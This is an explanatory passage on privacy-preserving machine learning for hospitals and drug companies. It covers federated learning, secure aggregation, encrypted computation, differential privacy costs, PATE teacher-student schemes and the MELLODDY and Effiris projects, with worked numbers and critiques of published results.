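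The method has no DP guarantee, and the researchers don't claim one. It publishes the non-sensitive records unchanged, so anyone can see whether a particular one is in the dataset, which DP does not allow at any finite ε. Even for the sensitive records, the researchers chose the amount of noise based on its effect on models, not on the most that one record could change the output. The method is also meant to destroy a general pattern, which is nearly the opposite of DP's purpose of hiding individual records while keeping general patterns learnable.

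How well the noise would work against a determined opponent is unknown, because the experiments assumed that recipients train on the noised data unchanged. Someone who adds clean measurements from another source, or identifies and removes the altered molecules, might recover much of the pattern.

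## Federated learning and encrypted computation

Privacy law or competition often stops hospitals from pooling their records, even though differential privacy (DP) would need less noise with a larger dataset. Federated learning lets them train a classifier together while each keeps its own records. NIST's *Protecting Trained Models in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning* distinguishes input privacy, which hides the records during training, from output privacy, which limits what the finished model reveals about them. Federated learning and encryption provide input privacy, and DP provides output privacy.

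### One round of federated averaging

Google researchers proposed the standard method, federated averaging, in 2017. A central server coordinates the training, and each round has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model parameters to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for a while.
3. Each hospital sends back its new parameters or the change in them, known as an update.
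4. The server averages what it receives, giving each hospital a weight proportional to its number of records.

Suppose three hospitals have 5,000, 3,000 and 2,000 records, and local training moves one coefficient from 0.50 to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70 respectively. The new joint value, weighted by number of records, is 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.56.

If each hospital takes a single gradient step on all its records, the weighted average of those steps is exactly the step that training on pooled data would take, so federation doesn't reduce accuracy. But the hospitals have to send the whole model back and forth for every step. They usually take many local steps per round instead, and their models diverge between rounds, especially if their patients differ.

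Federated learning can generate heavy network traffic. In *Federated Learning with Differential Privacy for Ultrasound Breast Cancer Classification*, Makhanov, Abdikenov and colleagues (2026) simulated eight hospitals. A small network with 3.4 million parameters required 218 megabytes of traffic per round. The largest networks required more than 8,800 megabytes per round, or more than 880 gigabytes over the 100 rounds of training.

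### What an update reveals

Hospitals compute their updates from patient records, so the updates can reveal those records. Suppose the first layer of a network multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant. For a single patient, the gradient of the constant is an error term e, and the gradient of each weight is e times the feature. A server that receives 0.2 for the constant and 0.12 for a weight can divide 0.12 by 0.2 to recover the feature, 0.6. This division no longer works when the gradients are averaged over a batch of patients, but the malicious server in Ziller and colleagues' experiments set the batch size to one.

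*Exploring the Relationship Between Privacy and Utility in Mobile Health* (Shen, Francisco and colleagues, 2023) simulated a less powerful attacker, an employee who could read everything on the server but could not interfere with training. The study used data from 4,274 medical interns who wore fitness trackers and rated their mood every day. A federated network learned to predict mood from sleep, steps, heart rate and similar data, and the employee wanted to know which participants had below-average mood. The employee already knew the answer for a few participants, computed gradients from their data, and trained a second network to distinguish the gradients of the two groups.

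With federated learning alone, this attack reached an AUC above 0.90 in the worst case. An attacker who knew the mood of 10 participants could correctly classify a large majority of the others. The people with the lowest mood, who probably have the most to lose from exposure, were the easiest to identify.

Shen and colleagues then had each device clip its update to a length of 1 and add Gaussian noise to every component. With a noise standard deviation of 0.2, the attacker's AUC fell to about 0.59. The share of the variation in mood that the model explains (R²) fell by 17% in relative terms, and training took 41% longer.

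The researchers report the noise level but not ε, which a formal calculation would put in the tens for a single update, a very weak guarantee. The noise still hinders the attack because it is added to every parameter. In a network with 10,000 parameters, the noise would have a length of about 20, compared with at most 1 for the update. However, the simulated attacker used gradients from only one point in training. An employee who stored a participant's updates over many rounds could average out some of the noise, so the real risk may be higher than an AUC of 0.59 suggests.

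### Secure aggregation

The server needs only the sum of the updates, and secure aggregation prevents it from seeing anything else. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 4, 7 and −2 for some parameter. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number between 0 and 99, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. All sums wrap around at 100, as hours do at 12 on a clock.

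| Hospital | Update | Mask with A | Mask with B | Mask with C | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | – | +50 | +31 | 85 |
| B | 7 | −50 | – | +84 | 41 |
| C | −2 | −31 | −84 | – | 83 |

The three numbers add up to 209, which wraps around to 9, the true sum, because the masks cancel out. The server can't learn anything about hospital A's update from the 85 it received, because with random masks every number from 0 to 99 was equally likely. Real systems do the same for millions of parameters and generate the masks from keys that each pair of participants shares. They must first round the updates to whole numbers, which normally has a negligible effect on accuracy.

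If a hospital loses its connection during a round, its masks no longer cancel. Most systems therefore give the other hospitals encrypted fragments from which they can jointly rebuild the missing masks. Secure aggregation also can't stop hospitals from combining their updates to work out another's. If A and B know the sum, they can subtract their own updates to get C's. With only two hospitals, each can always work out the other's update.

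### Pooling, federation and noise on the same X-rays

In *End-to-end privacy preserving deep learning on multi-institutional medical imaging*, Kaissis, Ziller and colleagues (2021) compared these options on one task and reported the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). They trained a network to detect pneumonia in 5,163 chest X-rays of children, divided among three sites, and tested it on two external sets of X-rays. Their software, PriMIA, combines federated learning, secure aggregation and differential privacy.

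| Training | MCC, test set 1 | MCC, test set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Federated | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Federated with secure aggregation | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Federated with secure aggregation and DP (ε = 6) | 0.76 | 0.77 |

Networks trained at one site alone had an MCC of only 0.37 to 0.51.

Federation lowered MCC by 0.01 to 0.02, and the noise lowered it by 0.06 to 0.07. Secure aggregation appears to lower it by another 0.01 to 0.02, but this difference may well be chance, because the server receives the same sum apart from rounding. In Ziller and colleagues' later tests on skin images, MCC varied by about as much between identical runs without noise. The abstract describes the X-ray network as on par with locally trained, unprotected ones. This description is fair for federation and secure aggregation, but the network with DP is clearly worse than the one trained on pooled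 data.

Training on a single site's data reduced accuracy far more than any of the protections did. The fully protected network's MCC was about 11% lower than with pooled data, while the single-site networks' MCCs were 40% to 57% lower. Pooling is the right baseline for measuring the accuracy loss from protection. But a hospital that can't legally pool its data has to choose between a joint model and its own, and here the joint model's MCC was at least 0.25 higher, even with noise.

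Other hospitals may gain less than these three small sites did. A hospital that already has a very large image collection needs partners less. The training images also came from one public collection, so the sites probably differed less than independent hospitals would. The formal privacy guarantee at ε = 6 is weak, but Kaissis and colleagues found that an attack on the gradients could not reconstruct usable images from the protected system.

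### Newer tests on medical images

Makhanov and colleagues also found that federation reduced accuracy only a little, while noise reduced it a lot. They divided 15,847 breast ultrasound images among their eight simulated hospitals and trained seven types of network. The table shows the accuracy of the best network in each case, and the accuracy of always choosing the most common class.

| Task | Most common class | Pooled | Federated | Federated with noise |
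|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal or abnormal | 67% | 98.8% | 98.5% | 85.8% |
| Benign or malignant | 56% | 88.0% | 90.0% | 68.4% |
| Normal, benign or malignant | 43% | 90.3% | 89.5% | 54.8% |

When Makhanov and colleagues added noise, individual networks lost 10 to 50 percentage points of accuracy. On the easiest task, one network fell to 49.9%, far below what it would have scored by labeling every image abnormal. The study doesn't report MCC, and each result comes from a single run.

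The level of privacy achieved with these losses is also unclear. The abstract gives an ε below 1, while the text estimates 270, or 30,250 by simple addition. Neither of the larger estimates accounts for the researchers adding noise to the average gradient of each batch of 32 images instead of the sum, which makes the noise 32 times as strong as in standard DP-SGD. One image can change the average by at most 1.5/32, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3, which is 64 times as large. If training uses each image 500 times, the effective ratio falls to 64/√500, or 2.9, which corresponds to an ε between 1 and 2. The large losses therefore came with much stronger noise than an ε of 270 suggests.

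The amount of noise may not explain the whole loss of accuracy. One network's accuracy fell from 98.5% to about 84% with the weakest noise tested, but only about 2 more points when the noise was six times as strong. Either the weakest noise already obscured most of the signal, or clipping and unsuitable training settings caused much of the loss.

Differences between hospitals can reduce accuracy as much as noise does. Mao, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Evaluation of Federated Learning on Multi-organ Images*, tested 20 federated methods on 22 medical datasets, each divided among five simulated participants. They compared an even division with one that gave each participant a different mix of classes. With the uneven division, average accuracy fell from 69% to 51% for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease and from 59% to 39% for grading knee X-rays. It hardly changed for recognising abdominal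 organs (81% to 80%) and did not differ significantly for retinal disease. The tiny accuracy loss from federation in the X-ray study therefore cannot be assumed to hold for hospitals with very different patients.

Mao and colleagues also added noise to the parameters that participants send. They call the noise scale ε, so in their results a larger ε means more noise, the opposite of its usual meaning. They did not clip the updates, so there is no formal guarantee at all. These are the accuracies for two of their methods:

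| Dataset and method | No noise | Scale 0.01 | Scale 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, federated averaging | 77.6% | 77.6% | 66.8% |
| Skin lesions, split learning | 78.5% | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| Abdominal organs, federated averaging | 82.0% | 80.3% | 63.2% |
| Abdominal organs, split learning | 83.8% | 82.5% | 83.0% |

The drop on the skin images is worse than the accuracy figure suggests. About 67% of the images show ordinary moles, so a classifier with 66.8% accuracy may be labelling nearly everything as a mole, which would give an MCC close to 0.

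The noise does not seem to reduce the accuracy of split learning. Each participant runs only the first layers of the network and sends their output to the server, which runs the rest, so noise on the participants' parameters may affect only a small part of the model. But the output of the first layers can itself reveal a lot about an image, so the stable accuracy is not evidence that split learning protects privacy without losing accuracy.

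### Why noise often costs more in a federation

Suppose eight hospitals of equal size train a model together with DP-SGD. If a trusted server held all their records, it would add noise with standard deviation s to the sum of the clipped gradients. In a federation without secure aggregation, the server receives each hospital's sum separately, so each hospital has to add noise of size s to its own. The combined noise then has a standard deviation of √8 × s, or about 2.8s, for the same ε. Matching the noise level of pooled training would take about 2.8 times the ε or 2.8 times as many records.

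For K hospitals, the factor is √K. If every participant has only one record, it becomes √n, the gap between local and central DP.

Secure aggregation can close this gap. The server sees only the total, so each of the eight hospitals can add noise of size s/√8, or 0.35s, and the total noise is s again. NIST describes a version of this approach and notes that it protects the finished model even if the server is malicious. But the hospitals must trust one another. If four of the eight secretly leave out their noise, the total noise falls to 0.71s and everyone's guarantee weakens. Cautious hospitals therefore add more than their share, which lowers accuracy.

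Another difficulty is that small hospitals need more noise. The simulated hospitals in the ultrasound study had between 847 and 3,247 images. With a batch size of 32 everywhere, each image at the smallest hospital has a 3.8% chance of being in a given batch, compared with 1% at the largest. The smallest hospital therefore needs almost four times as much noise for the same ε and number of steps.

Accuracy falls much further if the federation hides whole participants instead of single records. Each participant then clips its entire update to a length C, and the noise must be large enough to hide that update. With a noise multiplier of 1 and a million parameters, the noise in the average has a length of about 1,000C divided by the number of participants. This is 100 times the longest possible average update for 10 hospitals, but only 1% of it for 100,000 phones. Hiding whole participants can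 therefore work for phone users, but a handful of hospitals could not train a useful model this way.

### Ten drug companies train a joint model

In the European project MELLODDY, ten pharmaceutical companies trained joint models on data they treat as trade secrets. The data included more than 2.6 billion measurements of over 21 million molecules, according to the results paper, *MELLODDY* (2022). Oldenhof, Ács and colleagues (2022) describe the system in *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery*.

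The companies shared only the first part of the network, which turns a molecule's structure into a general description. Each company kept its own final part, which predicts the results of its laboratory tests, so the others didn't learn what it was testing for. The server combined the companies' gradients after every training step, not after many local steps.

Oldenhof and colleagues report that membership inference was more than 90% accurate when the attacker could see a single company's update. The project considered differential privacy but rejected it because the loss of accuracy was unacceptable, and chose secure aggregation instead. The companies also added a shared mask, unknown to the server, so that the server couldn't read even the total of their updates.

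A company can still attack the combined update and find out that one of the other nine has used a certain compound, though not which one. If a company leaves the project and the attack no longer detects the compound, the others can guess that the departing company had used it. Oldenhof and colleagues suggest a contract that allows companies to join or leave only in groups.

All ten companies got better models. Classification typically improved by 4% and the prediction of numerical values by 2%. The models could also make confident predictions for a 10% wider range of molecules. A more recent review, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, puts the last figure at 12%.

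The first two percentages measure how much of the remaining distance to a perfect score the joint model covered. According to the review, the companies' own classifiers had an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect. A 4% improvement on a score of 0.70 gives 0.712, and a 2% improvement on an R² of 0.35 gives 0.363. Gains were markedly larger for tests of safety and of how the body processes a drug.

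These gains are far smaller than those of the three X-ray sites, probably because each company already had a huge collection and ran different laboratory tests from the others. The small gains also help explain why the project rejected DP. If the joint model is only 0.012 better than a company's own, even a small loss of accuracy would make joining pointless.

The third year of the project used $1.19 million of computing for 219 training and evaluation jobs, or about $5,400 each. A model typically needed 20 passes over the data, and each pass took 1.7 to 12.9 hours, so training took about 1.5 to 11 days. Communication and memory were the main bottlenecks.

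Drug companies have continued to work this way. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* reports that Eli Lilly gives other companies access to some of its models and in return trains the models on those companies' data without seeing it. Five companies are also running a pilot on biological drugs such as antibodies.

### Computing on data that nobody can read

Secure aggregation protects only addition, but other techniques can protect a whole calculation. Suppose a clinic wants the hospital's classifier to assess an X-ray. The clinic doesn't want to show the image to anyone, and the hospital doesn't want to hand over its classifier.

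In secure multi-party computation, several machines calculate a result together without any of them seeing the inputs. One common way is to split every number into random shares, so that each machine sees only random numbers. If sums wrap around at 100, the number 7 can be split into 61 and 46, and the number 5 into 88 and 17. The first machine receives 61 and 88 and adds them to get 49. The second receives 46 and 17 and gets 63. Together, 49 and 63 make 112, which wraps around to 12, the correct answer.

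Machines computing on secret shares can add without communicating, but they have to exchange messages for every multiplication. Comparisons, which neural networks use constantly, need even more messages. The inputs stay hidden as long as the machines don't combine their shares, so different organisations should run them. Kaissis and colleagues used this technique to classify X-rays with their trained network while hiding both the images and the network.

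Homomorphic encryption needs only one machine to do the calculation. The clinic encrypts the image and keeps the key, the hospital's server calculates with the encrypted numbers, and the clinic decrypts the answer. The server never sees the image or the result. The most common schemes for this kind of work support only addition and multiplication, so programmers have to approximate other operations.

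With secure hardware, a processor reserves part of its memory that even the machine's owner can't read. It also signs a statement identifying the program running there, so a clinic can check the program before sending data. The data arrive encrypted, and the processor decrypts them only inside the protected area. Users have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly extracted secrets from such chips by observing timing or memory use.

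Secure hardware, multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption barely affect accuracy, because they carry out essentially the same calculation as an unprotected computer. Small differences can come from rounding and from the approximations in homomorphic encryption. The main drawback is longer computing time. Secure hardware runs at close to normal speed, while multi-party computation is limited mainly by the traffic between machines. Homomorphic encryption is usually the slowest, often by several orders of magnitude. Oldenhof and colleagues considered both cryptographic techniques less practical for large datasets such as MELLODDY's, where training on billions of measurements takes much more computation than classifying one X-ray.

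A partial solution is to protect only the averaging step. Makhanov and colleagues cite a network of 12 hospitals in eight countries that trained a model to outline tumours. Its server averaged the hospitals' models inside a trusted environment, which avoided the accuracy loss that noise causes.

| Method | What it hides | From whom | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Raw records | The server and other participants | The updates don't give the records away |
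| Secure aggregation | Individual updates | The server | Participants don't collude with the server |
| Multi-party computation | Inputs and intermediate results | Each computing machine | The machines don't collude |
| Homomorphic encryption | Inputs and results | The computing server | The server never gets the key |
| Secure hardware | Everything inside the protected area | The machine's owner | The chip is secure |
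| DP | Whether any one record was used | Everyone who sees the output | The noise is correct and stays secret |

### Encryption does not protect the released model

Encryption hides the training calculation, but even a perfectly encrypted network ends up with practically the same parameters as one trained openly on the same data, and it memorises the same records. Krüger and colleagues' attacks on drug-discovery models used only the models' outputs, so they would work just as well on a model trained under encryption. NIST cites experiments in which researchers extracted social security numbers from trained language models and training with DP prevented the attack.

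Data holders can therefore use encryption during training and DP for the model they release. The accuracy loss then comes almost entirely from the DP noise and, as in central training, depends on the model. NIST reports that it is often easy to train accurate versions of simpler models, such as logistic regression and decision trees, this way, and that two teams did so in a competition run by the UK and US governments.

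Encryption sometimes makes DP possible. Suppose a hospital has patients' diagnoses and an insurer has the same people's prescriptions. Before they can train a joint model, they have to match the two sets of records. Noise added before that step would prevent the records from matching, so it has to be added after the records are combined. According to NIST, either a trusted participant can add the noise, or the hospital and insurer can add it inside an encrypted computation so that neither sees the other's records.

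## Sharing a model's predictions instead of records

Hospitals in a federation can exchange predictions instead of gradients or model parameters. Each hospital trains a classifier, the teacher, on its own records and uses it to label a set of unlabeled public cases. A new classifier, the student, learns from these cases and the teachers' labels, and the hospitals publish only the student.

The teachers can be different types of model, so one hospital can use decision trees and another a neural network. They also send little data, since ten thousand yes-or-no labels take up little more than a kilobyte, far less than the parameters of even a small network. But the labels still depend on private records and can reveal something about them. Some versions of the scheme add noise to limit this, and others rely on the labels being only indirectly related to the records.

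### A noisy vote among teachers

Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced the best-known version with noise, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE). A single data holder can use it:

1. Divide the private records into separate parts, so that each record is in only one.
2. Train a teacher on each part, by any method and without noise.
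3. Show the teachers a public case and count their votes for each class.
4. Add Laplace noise to every count.
5. Tell the student which class has the highest noisy count, and nothing else.

One patient's record can affect only one teacher. At worst it changes that teacher's vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. With noise of scale b, each label therefore satisfies pure DP with ε = 2/b. The main experiments used 250 teachers and a scale of 20, so each label costs ε = 0.1. (The paper gives 0.05 in its description of the experiments, but 0.1 follows from its own theorem.)

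If the winning class leads the runner-up by g votes, the noise reverses their order with probability

(2 + g/b) / (4e^(g/b)).

When the vote is 180 to 50, the added noise puts the runner-up ahead only 0.3% of the time. When the vote is 110 to 100, this happens 38% of the time, so the label is not much better than a random choice between the two classes.

A clear vote also reveals less, because the student would almost certainly have received the same label if any one teacher had voted differently. Papernot and colleagues therefore calculate each label's privacy loss from the teachers' actual votes, using the moments accountant, as in DP-SGD. At the highest order they compute (λ = 8), and counting only the top two classes, the 180-to-50 vote adds about a fiftieth of the worst-case amount, while the 110-to-100 vote adds the full amount.

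For 100 labels, simple addition gives a total of ε = 10, advanced composition gives 5.8, and the vote-by-vote accounting gives 2.04. But the last figure depends on the private records, so publishing it reveals a little about them. Papernot and colleagues explain how to add noise to ε, but the values they report don't include that noise.

The total privacy loss stops growing once the student has its labels. Post-processing preserves differential privacy, so the data holder can publish the student's parameters and let anyone query it without limit. The teachers must stay secret because they memorise records, as ordinary classifiers do.

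### The first results and what made them possible

In 2016, a student model with 100 noisy labels reached 98.0% accuracy on MNIST's handwritten digits at ε = 2.04, compared with 99.2% for a network trained on all the private images. Because the ten classes are about equally common, this corresponds to an MCC of about 0.98 instead of 0.99. DP-SGD had reached 97% accuracy at ε = 8 that year.

The student was far more accurate than its teachers. Each teacher was trained on only about 240 images, and their average accuracy was 84%. Their noisy vote was 93% accurate. The student improved on that because it also trained on about 9,000 unlabelled images, and once a network has learned that the images form ten distinct groups, it needs only a few labels. Papernot and colleagues warn that this may work less well for medical data, whose categories were not designed to look different.

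The student's unlabelled images came from MNIST's own test set, so they resembled the private images as closely as possible. DP-SGD doesn't need such images, which makes the comparison with it somewhat unfair. *DP-SGD vs PATE* (2021) notes that PATE can't work in its usual form without public data.

### Refusing to answer

The first of two changes in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) was to replace Laplace noise with Gaussian noise, which produces fewer extreme values. When both have the same standard deviation, Laplace noise reverses a lead of four standard deviations 0.7% of the time, and Gaussian noise does so 0.2% of the time. The difference matters more when there are many classes, because any of them can win by receiving an unusually large amount of noise. *Beyond Laplace and Gaussian* (2025) later tried a wider family of distributions and found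 Gaussian noise close to the best at preserving the true winner.

The new version also doesn't label every example. Before releasing a label, it adds noise to the highest vote count, and the student gets the label only if the noisy count reaches a threshold. This saves privacy budget on close votes, whose labels are the most likely to be wrong.

The check is imprecise because it has to be private too, which requires adding noise. On MNIST, the threshold was 200 of 250 votes and the noise had a standard deviation of 150. A unanimous vote then passes 63% of the time, and a winner with only 110 votes (44%) passes 27% of the time. Larger ensembles can separate these cases better. With 5,000 teachers, a threshold of 3,500 votes and a noise standard deviation of 1,500, a unanimous vote passes 84% of the time and a winner with 44% of the votes passes 19% of the time.

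| Dataset | No noise | Original PATE | 2018 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 98.0% (ε = 2.04) | 98.5% (ε = 1.97) |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 92.8% | 90.7% (ε = 8.19) | 91.6% (ε = 4.96) |
| Adult | 85.0% | 83.0% (ε = 2.66) | 83.7% (ε = 1.90) |
| Glyph | 82.2% | 72.4% (ε = 4.3) | 75.5% (ε = 2.03) |

Glyph is the hardest test. It contains images of 150 typed symbols, with some classes five times as common as others and at least 10% of the labels wrong. PATE loses about 7 points of accuracy there, but only about 1 on the other three datasets. Another version also skips queries where the student's prediction already matches the teachers', and it reached 73.2% on Glyph at ε = 0.84. These ε values don't include the noise needed to publish them safely, which Papernot and colleagues estimate would raise them by less than half.

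### Enough teachers, and enough records for each

Glyph had 65 million private images, so each of its 5,000 teachers could learn from 13,000. If the hospital with 10,000 patients trained 250 teachers, each would learn from 40 patients, about four of them sick.

With fewer teachers, each would train on more records and be more accurate, but the noise would change the result of their vote more often. At scale 20, noise reverses a unanimous vote of ten teachers 38% of the time, the same rate as for a vote of 110 to 100, because the margin is ten in both cases. The hospital could train 25 teachers on 400 patients each and reduce the scale to 2. The noise would then be as small relative to the votes as with 250 teachers, but each label would use ε = 1 of the privacy budget instead of 0.1.

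Rare diseases are a more basic problem. If ten of the hospital's patients have some subtype, at most ten of the 250 teachers are trained on a case. Even if all ten identified the subtype perfectly, the other 240 would outvote them. Mohammadi and colleagues write that PATE generally does well when an ensemble can mitigate class imbalance, but an ensemble can't do that when most teachers have no examples of the small class.

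Several variants are meant to make better use of the same records. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) cites one that uses nearest neighbours to avoid dividing the data. Aguilera-Martínez and Berzal describe others that let people choose their own ε. Records whose owners choose a larger ε go to several teachers, or the teachers trained on them get more weight in the vote.

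### Noise added by each participant

In PATE, someone has to see the true vote counts before adding noise. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Differentially private knowledge transfer for federated learning* with PrivateKT, in which participants randomise their own predictions. In each round, the server sends out the current model and a few public cases, mostly ones the model is unsure about. Each participant trains the model on local data and predicts a class for each case. Using randomised response, it sends each prediction with probability β and otherwise sends a class drawn at random.

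For K cases and C classes, a total of ε per round requires

β = (e^(ε/K) − 1) / (e^(ε/K) − 1 + C).

With ten classes and ε = 5, participants can send their real prediction 53% of the time when asked about two cases, but only 3% of the time when asked about 20, so the method asks about very few. The server can correct the average for the random answers. If 60% of participants predict "7" for one of two cases, about 36.4% of the messages for that case will be "7". The server subtracts the 4.7% expected from random answers and divides by 0.53, which recovers roughly 60%.

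Other federated methods have to add noise to thousands of parameters or predictions. At ε = 5, this noise reduced the accuracy of federated averaging on MNIST by about 87%, to roughly the level of guessing. PrivateKT still reached about 94% accuracy at ε = 2, and in the best case came within 1% of the accuracy of a model trained on pooled data.

The stated ε covers only one round. A participant who joined 50 rounds at ε = 5 would have a total ε of 250 by simple addition. Qi and colleagues say that shuffling the messages, so that the server can't tell who sent them, prevents this accumulation. Shuffling makes it harder to link messages to a person, but it requires trust in whoever does it, and the local guarantee still weakens with every round. The public cases were again ideal, since the researchers took them from the original training data, setting aside 20% of it. They also found that PrivateKT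 fell further behind pooled training on larger datasets.

### Eight drug companies and no noise

The drug industry has used the teacher-student scheme without noise. Lhasa Limited, a British developer of software for predicting toxicity, tested it with eight pharmaceutical companies in 2018, according to the company's *Effiris*. The task was to predict whether a molecule blocks hERG, a potassium channel whose blockage can disturb the heartbeat.

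*From Private Data to Shared Knowledge*, by Hanser, Johnston and colleagues, describes the method. Each company trained a teacher model on between 3,000 and 70,000 of its own measurements. Lhasa sampled a million public molecules and kept 350,000 that were not too similar to each other. Every teacher then estimated the probability that each of these molecules blocks the channel.

To combine the answers, Lhasa weighted each one by its reliability, which depends on how close the molecule is to the teacher's training data. Suppose one teacher gives a molecule a 90% chance of blocking the channel, with a reliability of 0.8, and another gives it 30%, with a reliability of 0.2. The joint label is then 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%. Lhasa trained the student on only the most confident labels, 22,000 in all, split equally between the two classes.

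Lhasa Limited's *Anticipating and mitigating adverse drug reactions through machine learning* (2020) reports that the student had an MCC of 0.546 on about 4,500 other public molecules, while the teachers ranged from 0.270 to 0.539. The student beat the average teacher by a large margin, 0.15, but the best teacher by only 0.007. That is less than the standard error of an MCC on a test set of this size, so the claim that the student outperformed every company's model is weak for the best one. The student passed the average teacher once it had three teachers and improved little beyond four. Removing any single company barely changed its performance.

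The project grew into a platform called Effiris. Before the partners could combine labels for more targets, they had to agree on which targets and laboratory tests to use and on how strongly a compound must act to count as active, as Fowkes, Sartini and colleagues (2021), in *Aligning data from public and proprietary sources to develop federated QSAR models*, explain. Lhasa Limited's *Using privacy-preserving federated learning to enable pre-competitive cross-industry knowledge sharing* gives the MCC of students trained only on the shared labels for eight targets, mostly receptors and enzymes that a drug should not affect by accident:

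| COX-1 | COX-2 | GABA-A | SERT | DRD2 | CHRM1 | CHRM2 | hERG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.36 |

Lhasa required an MCC above 0.2 for success and counted six successes, though SERT and GABA-A have nearly equal scores on opposite sides of that threshold. It attributes the two failures mainly to strongly biased private data at all the companies. The hERG result is lower than in the first experiment, but the tests differed, so the scheme didn't necessarily get worse.

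Companies can also train a hybrid model on the shared labels, their own data and public data, rather than rely on the student. For the six successful targets, hybrids raised the average MCC from 0.50 to 0.54. Coverage, the share of molecules for which a model makes a confident prediction, rose from 50% to 71%. The wider coverage is arguably the more valuable gain, since chemists constantly move on to new kinds of molecules.

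### An independent test at Roche

Most of these results come from the organisation that developed the method. Bassani, Brigo and Andrews-Morger (2023), in *Federated Learning in Computational Toxicology*, tested Effiris for the drug company Roche, one of seven companies that contributed labels for this test. They trained models on molecules Roche measured before 2020 and tested them on later ones, which is close to how a company would use the models.

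Joint models usually did not outperform Roche's own. On GABA-A, Roche's best model had an MCC of 0.68, compared with 0.60 for the best Effiris model. Roche's model also scored highest on hERG. Effiris models refined on Roche's data scored highest on CHRM1 (0.56) and COX-2 (0.29), with Roche's own models second. On the fifth target, a serotonin receptor, adding the shared labels to Roche's data raised the MCC by at most 0.03.

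Bassani and colleagues scored the Effiris models only on molecules for which those models made confident predictions, but scored Roche's models on all the molecules, which favored Effiris. The rules of the test also didn't allow anyone to tune the Effiris models, which put them at a disadvantage.

A likely reason for the small gains is that the public molecules overlapped little with Roche's. A teacher's predictions are unreliable for molecules unlike those in its training data, and the student is trained on those predictions as if they were measurements. *IMFLKD* describes the same difficulty for federated learning in general and cites methods that generate artificial public cases instead. Coverage did increase at Roche, and Bassani and colleagues expect small and medium-sized companies to benefit more because they have less data.

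Hanser, who helped develop Lhasa's method, concludes in *Federated learning for molecular discovery* that all the studies reviewed show a real benefit in both performance and coverage. Roche's results support the claim about coverage much better than the one about performance. Sharing predictions also cannot replace measurements that no company has made. BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) reports that the lack of such measurements limits predictions of how drugs behave in the body and whether they work in patients.

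### What labels reveal without noise

Lhasa's method is now called FLuID, and an article on it appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2025. Sabnis and Delaunois (2025), two scientists at UCB, a company in the consortium, announced it in *Data-driven federated learning in drug discovery with knowledge distillation* and wrote that the process "ensures complete privacy". That claim is too strong because the scheme they describe adds no noise and therefore puts no formal limit on what the labels reveal.

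Bassani and colleagues are more careful and mention a small risk of leakage. They argue that nobody outside a company can access its teacher, that users see only the combined labels, and that anyone who did trace a label back would learn only about a public molecule. The risk is greater than the last argument implies. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*, showed that membership inference can succeed without querying a training record. Their attacks use other inputs whose predictions the record strongly influences. If a company has tested an unusual compound, its teacher's predictions for similar public molecules may reveal this.

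Jagielski and colleagues conclude that training a student model on a teacher's predictions gives only limited privacy by itself. Their attacks worked best when the teacher's and student's data were similar, which is also when the student learns the most. Averaging the eight companies' predictions should make traces of individual records harder to detect, but Lhasa still sees each company's separate answers. The reliability scores also leak information, because a high score means the company has tested something similar.

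The companies couldn't simply add PATE's noise to their eight votes, because at scale 20 it would flip even a unanimous vote 40% of the time. Reducing that to 1% would require ε = 1.3 per label, or about 29,000 in total for 22,000 labels by simple addition. The guarantee would be unusually broad, though. PATE's analysis allows a teacher to change completely, so the ε would cover a company's whole collection and not just one compound.

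If the companies wanted to protect only individual compounds, each could divide its data among 30 teachers, for 240 in all. The smallest contributor would then have about 100 measurements per teacher. Even the full-sized hERG teachers had MCCs of only 0.27 to 0.54, so the predictions of smaller ones would probably differ often, and close votes use up the most privacy budget.
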